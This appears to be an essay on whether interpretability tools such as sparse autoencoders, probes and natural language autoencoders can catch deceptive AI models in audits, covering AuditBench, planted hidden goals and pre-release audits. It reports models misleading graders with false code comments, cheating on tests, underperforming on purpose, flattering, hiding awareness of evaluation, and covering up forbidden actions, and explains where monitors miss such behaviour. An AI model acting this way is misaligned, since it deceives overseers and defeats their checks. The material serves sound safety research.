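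A misleading answer can also come from parts of the model that have nothing to do with deception. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that number instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this conclusion by showing that features for "ends in 91" were active on the original question. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An auditor who checked only the earlier part of the conversation for signs of deception would probably have found none.

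A capable model might also conceal a computation deliberately, which would make every kind of inspection less reliable.

There is good evidence that deceptive behaviour can depend on a rare trigger. It could plausibly be diffuse or redundant, but the chocolate answer is the closest these cases come to an example, and even there the features for the underlying goal were easy to find.

### Audits of models with planted goals

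Researchers have tested auditors several times on the model with the reward-model goal. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the original experiment, four teams of people tried to discover the goal and three succeeded. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that those agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them.

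Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the audit with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The researchers trained this tool and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. Their auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original experiment. The agent had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so a list of odd habits was not enough.

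Agents with the text tool could do this even without access to training data. Sparse features did not reliably raise the success rate in any version of the experiment. They pointed to single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea that connected them.

AuditBench covers many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to confess, using a stronger method for half. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

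With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internal information. It had another language model write a variety of text openings and let the model under investigation continue them. Sparse features provided "little benefit" for any type of model. They did help in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation that had learned it from documents:

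| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse features | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model that describes activations in words) | 14 |
| Varied openings for the model's reply | 15 |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 15 |

The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. This is a success, but the researchers chose the case as an example of a tool making a difference, so it does not show how often sparse features help. The other three tools also did better, and two of them did not look inside the model.

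All these audits were easier than a real one because researchers had planted the behaviours and the auditors knew there was something to find. The AuditBench agent always submitted ten guesses, so its success rate does not measure whether it could tell a model with a hidden behaviour from one without. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activity, and that concerning behaviours may be harder to find if they emerge more diffusely. Training the models against confessing made the test harder, but the success rates probably still overstate how often auditors would find goals that arise by accident.

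### Did the tools drop what the auditors needed?

One suspicious feature can be enough for an auditor to start an investigation, so pruning may do little harm even if it removes most of a mechanism's parts. Suppose a mechanism has 20 parts, any of which would attract attention, and each has a 10% chance of surviving pruning. If the chances are independent, at least one part survives 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). This reasoning works when the parts differ widely in size, but it fails for mechanism B because its 150 parts are all equally small, so a cut-off that removes one removes them all.

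The reward-model audits are the clearest case of a tool omitting what the auditor needed. Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for the invented study using a dictionary trained on text that included it. A later dictionary, a sparse autoencoder, was trained on the same layer, just before the middle of the model, but on text that left out the study. It had features for the habits but not for the motive. The text tool did find the motive. That alone is weak evidence that the motive was in the activations, because both halves of the tool began as copies of the model being audited and could have contained information about the study from the start. Together with the earlier feature, though, it is good evidence that the concept was in the activations and the later dictionary had no feature for it.

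The cause was the choice of training text, so changing a pruning threshold would not have helped. An auditor with access to the model's training data can avoid the problem by including that data, but outside auditors often lack access.

In other cases, the tool kept the evidence but the auditor did not use it. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. The sparse features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a direct clue. The auditing agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". Because of this gap, the poor results for sparse features do not measure how much selection hinders auditing.

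Auditing tools can also fail because the evidence is missing before any feature is ranked. This may have happened with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. None of the tools that used internal information helped to find the flattery. At least three of them, including the one based on sparse features, took their activations from the same kind of generic prompts, which would be unlikely to mention Anthropic.

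What counts as missing also depends on the auditor's question. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem involving the cosine of 23,423 and an answer suggested by the user. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. The graph is enough to show that the written reasoning was misleading, but it does not explain why the model relied on the suggestion, because the method took attention patterns as given.

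To test more directly whether selection hides the evidence, researchers could give an auditing agent the top 50 features, then the top 500, then all of them, with a capable model summarising the longer lists. If the agent succeeded more often with more features, the cut-off would be hiding useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and agent, so others could run this test.

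### Probes on raw activations

An auditor can avoid pruning by working with the activations directly. The usual method is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, so that the score is high for one group and low for the other.

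A probe can detect a signal that a sparse dictionary drops. The earlier signal has a size of 0.10 in each of 100 perpendicular directions, which is below the dictionary's cut-off. A probe that gives each direction a weight of 0.10 produces a score of 100 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1, as high as if the whole signal lay in one direction. The probe loses this advantage if the dictionary has learned a feature for the combined signal.

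The detectors that found signs of memorised documents in the reconstruction error are a real example of the same effect. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks before changing its research priorities in 2025. A probe is usually the better first choice for an auditor who knows what to look for and has good examples of it.

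Probes have a different selection effect, because each one measures only the property its labels define. A probe for lies about facts may not respond to a model that tells the truth selectively. *LatentQA* (2026) makes a similar point, that a probe that outputs one number or one word can capture only a limited range of behaviours. An auditor also needs labelled examples, which are hard to get for a kind of deception that nobody has seen. Sparse features need no labels until someone interprets them, which remains their main advantage for exploring a model without a hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both methods may miss information that a model does not store as a simple direction.

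Probes require little computation, which makes them suitable for continuous monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic, with activation probes as the first layer. The later layers are a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

Layers like these can introduce selection too. If each layer examined only what the previous one had flagged, three layers that each caught 90% of the cases reaching them would together catch only about 73%. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which could reveal what the probes miss.

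### Behavioural tests and other outside evidence

Even if a tool drops all signs of a deceptive computation, an auditor may still discover it another way. Behavioural tests often made this possible in AuditBench, where the three best tools all varied what the model responded to. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Another approach had the model write the user's next message. The model that flatters Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked for Anthropic. This clue led the agent to the trigger in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

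Auditors can also search the training data. The agents investigating the reward-model goal did very well when they could search only the text from the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. They did worse with access to all the training data, because they looked mainly in the later stages. This is also a selection effect, but the auditor's expectations caused it instead of a threshold.

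These alternatives help least with the models that are hardest to audit. In AuditBench, those models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess it. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. On average, the tools that used internal information slightly reduced success. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors could not tell from behaviour alone which models were underperforming on purpose.

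The value of a second method depends on whether it finds what the first one misses. Suppose an attribution graph has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous mechanism and behavioural tests have a 60% chance, and the auditor's initial suspicion is 10%. The table gives the suspicion that remains after clean results:

| Evidence | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|
| Attribution graph only | 7% |
| Both, if their failures are independent | 3% |
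| Both, if the tests find everything that the graph would | 4% |
| Both, for a trigger that neither includes | 10% |

Behavioural tests help most when the mechanism is diffuse or redundant, because the model's answer doesn't depend on how large the individual parts are. When the trigger is rare, they can fail for the same reason as the graph. The premise that no other evidence exists is therefore weak for deception that affects ordinary answers, but much stronger for deception that appears only in unusual circumstances.

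A model that can detect when it is being tested creates a similar problem, since it may behave well only during the test. Internal evidence is useful because the model's output may not show that it has detected the test.

### Internal evidence in audits before release

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge the work and had added the line to mislead the grader. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

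This is close to what an auditor of deception hopes to find. But a false statement was already visible in the code, so a careful reader could have caught the deception without looking inside the model. The internal evidence mainly helped explain the motive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often Opus 4.6 appeared to suspect it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if the tool described the model as being in an evaluation at any of them. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed the suspicion in words. Only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work met the criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

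No one can directly check what the model "believed", so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. It rose when they pushed the model's activity in a direction associated with testing and fell when they pushed the other way. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where they tried it, although some differences were small enough to be noise. These results give good reason to use the measure to compare evaluations, but not to treat a rate of 20% as a 20% belief.

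### How complete does an explanation have to be?

Some researchers respond to missing parts by trying to explain nearly everything. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track and had "a real chance of success", but that it would have to move fast to be ready in time.

With a nearly complete explanation, an auditor would no longer have to guess what the tool had dropped. If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model, they could in principle run only the explained part and discard the rest, along with any deception it contained. But the explained part might not be as well understood as it seems, because the exact strengths of its features could carry information missing from their labels. Current methods are also far from this standard. Lindsey and colleagues, whose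 method gave them insight into only about a quarter of prompts, wrote that there was "a very significant likelihood" of their method missing the computation that matters for safety.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability is unlikely to become highly reliable at detecting deception, though he had once believed the opposite. Supporters usually argue that a deceptive model can fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its internal activity. Nanda replied that this argument applies a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability, which has serious flaws of its own, such as reconstruction error. He asked how researchers could know they had not missed something, and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. He still thinks interpretability is worth having as one safeguard among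 several, because its mistakes should differ from those of other methods. He also allowed that future AI systems doing research might change this outlook.

His team made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that the team can address directly, with experiments to measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of evaluations was one of the cases that influenced him.

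Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had shifted to work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving and already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

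The change is partly due to urgency. Lindsey mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens one part of Nanda's argument. In 2025, he considered reading a model's written reasoning a more promising safeguard than interpretability, at least for the first very powerful systems. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, internal evidence becomes more important, even though it is incomplete.

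The two teams' decisions suggest that auditors should plan for tools that leave something out and look for other methods that fail in different places, though they do not prove that complete explanations are impossible. Nanda's position seems the most reasonable of the three for this purpose. He accepts that interpretability tools drop important parts of a model and concentrates on making sure the auditor has other evidence.

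### What tools that write text leave out

Tools that turn activations into text don't use a sparse dictionary's fixed list of features, but they also have to select what to include. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions are less than 500 tokens long, and because training rewards accurate reconstruction, it favors describing whatever makes up most of the activation. If each concept takes 100 tokens to describe, only five fit. Describing a concept that accounts for 10% of the variance can reduce the error by up to 0.10, while describing one that accounts for 1% can reduce it by only 0.01. Training therefore favors the five largest concepts, as a top-k rule would, even if the sixth determines what the model does. The descriptions in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study captured 60–80% of the variance, leaving 20–40% unexplained.

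The tool's early training also influences what it mentions. Before reconstruction training, it learned from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined the most important things a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. The researchers say this inevitably introduced unknown biases. About 95% of the training text resembled pretraining data, so long agent transcripts, which are common in real audits, made up a small share at most.

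An auditor then has to choose which layer and tokens to apply the tool to. In the reward-model audit, a version of the tool trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The auditor has to select tokens because writing 500 tokens about every activation is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool detected suspicion of a test less often than the model openly expressed it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens miss it about 60% of the time. But even descriptions of tokens next to the model's open statement did not mention the suspicion, so a larger sample would not have fully solved the problem.

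Text tools can also add false details, and the descriptions often contained errors about the text the model was reading. One description named a specific historical source when the text was about Korean historical records in general. Claims about broad themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Readers can therefore sensibly favour recurring themes, but an auditor who does so may miss something that appears at a single token. In the case of the rigged code tool, for example, the suspicious references appeared only where the model gave its answer.

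Finally, a model may contain information that it cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger other methods can detect but the model itself may be unable to describe. A tool built from a copy of that model could have the same limitation. They have not seen this in their audits, but an audit that relied only on the tool's text would be unlikely to reveal it.
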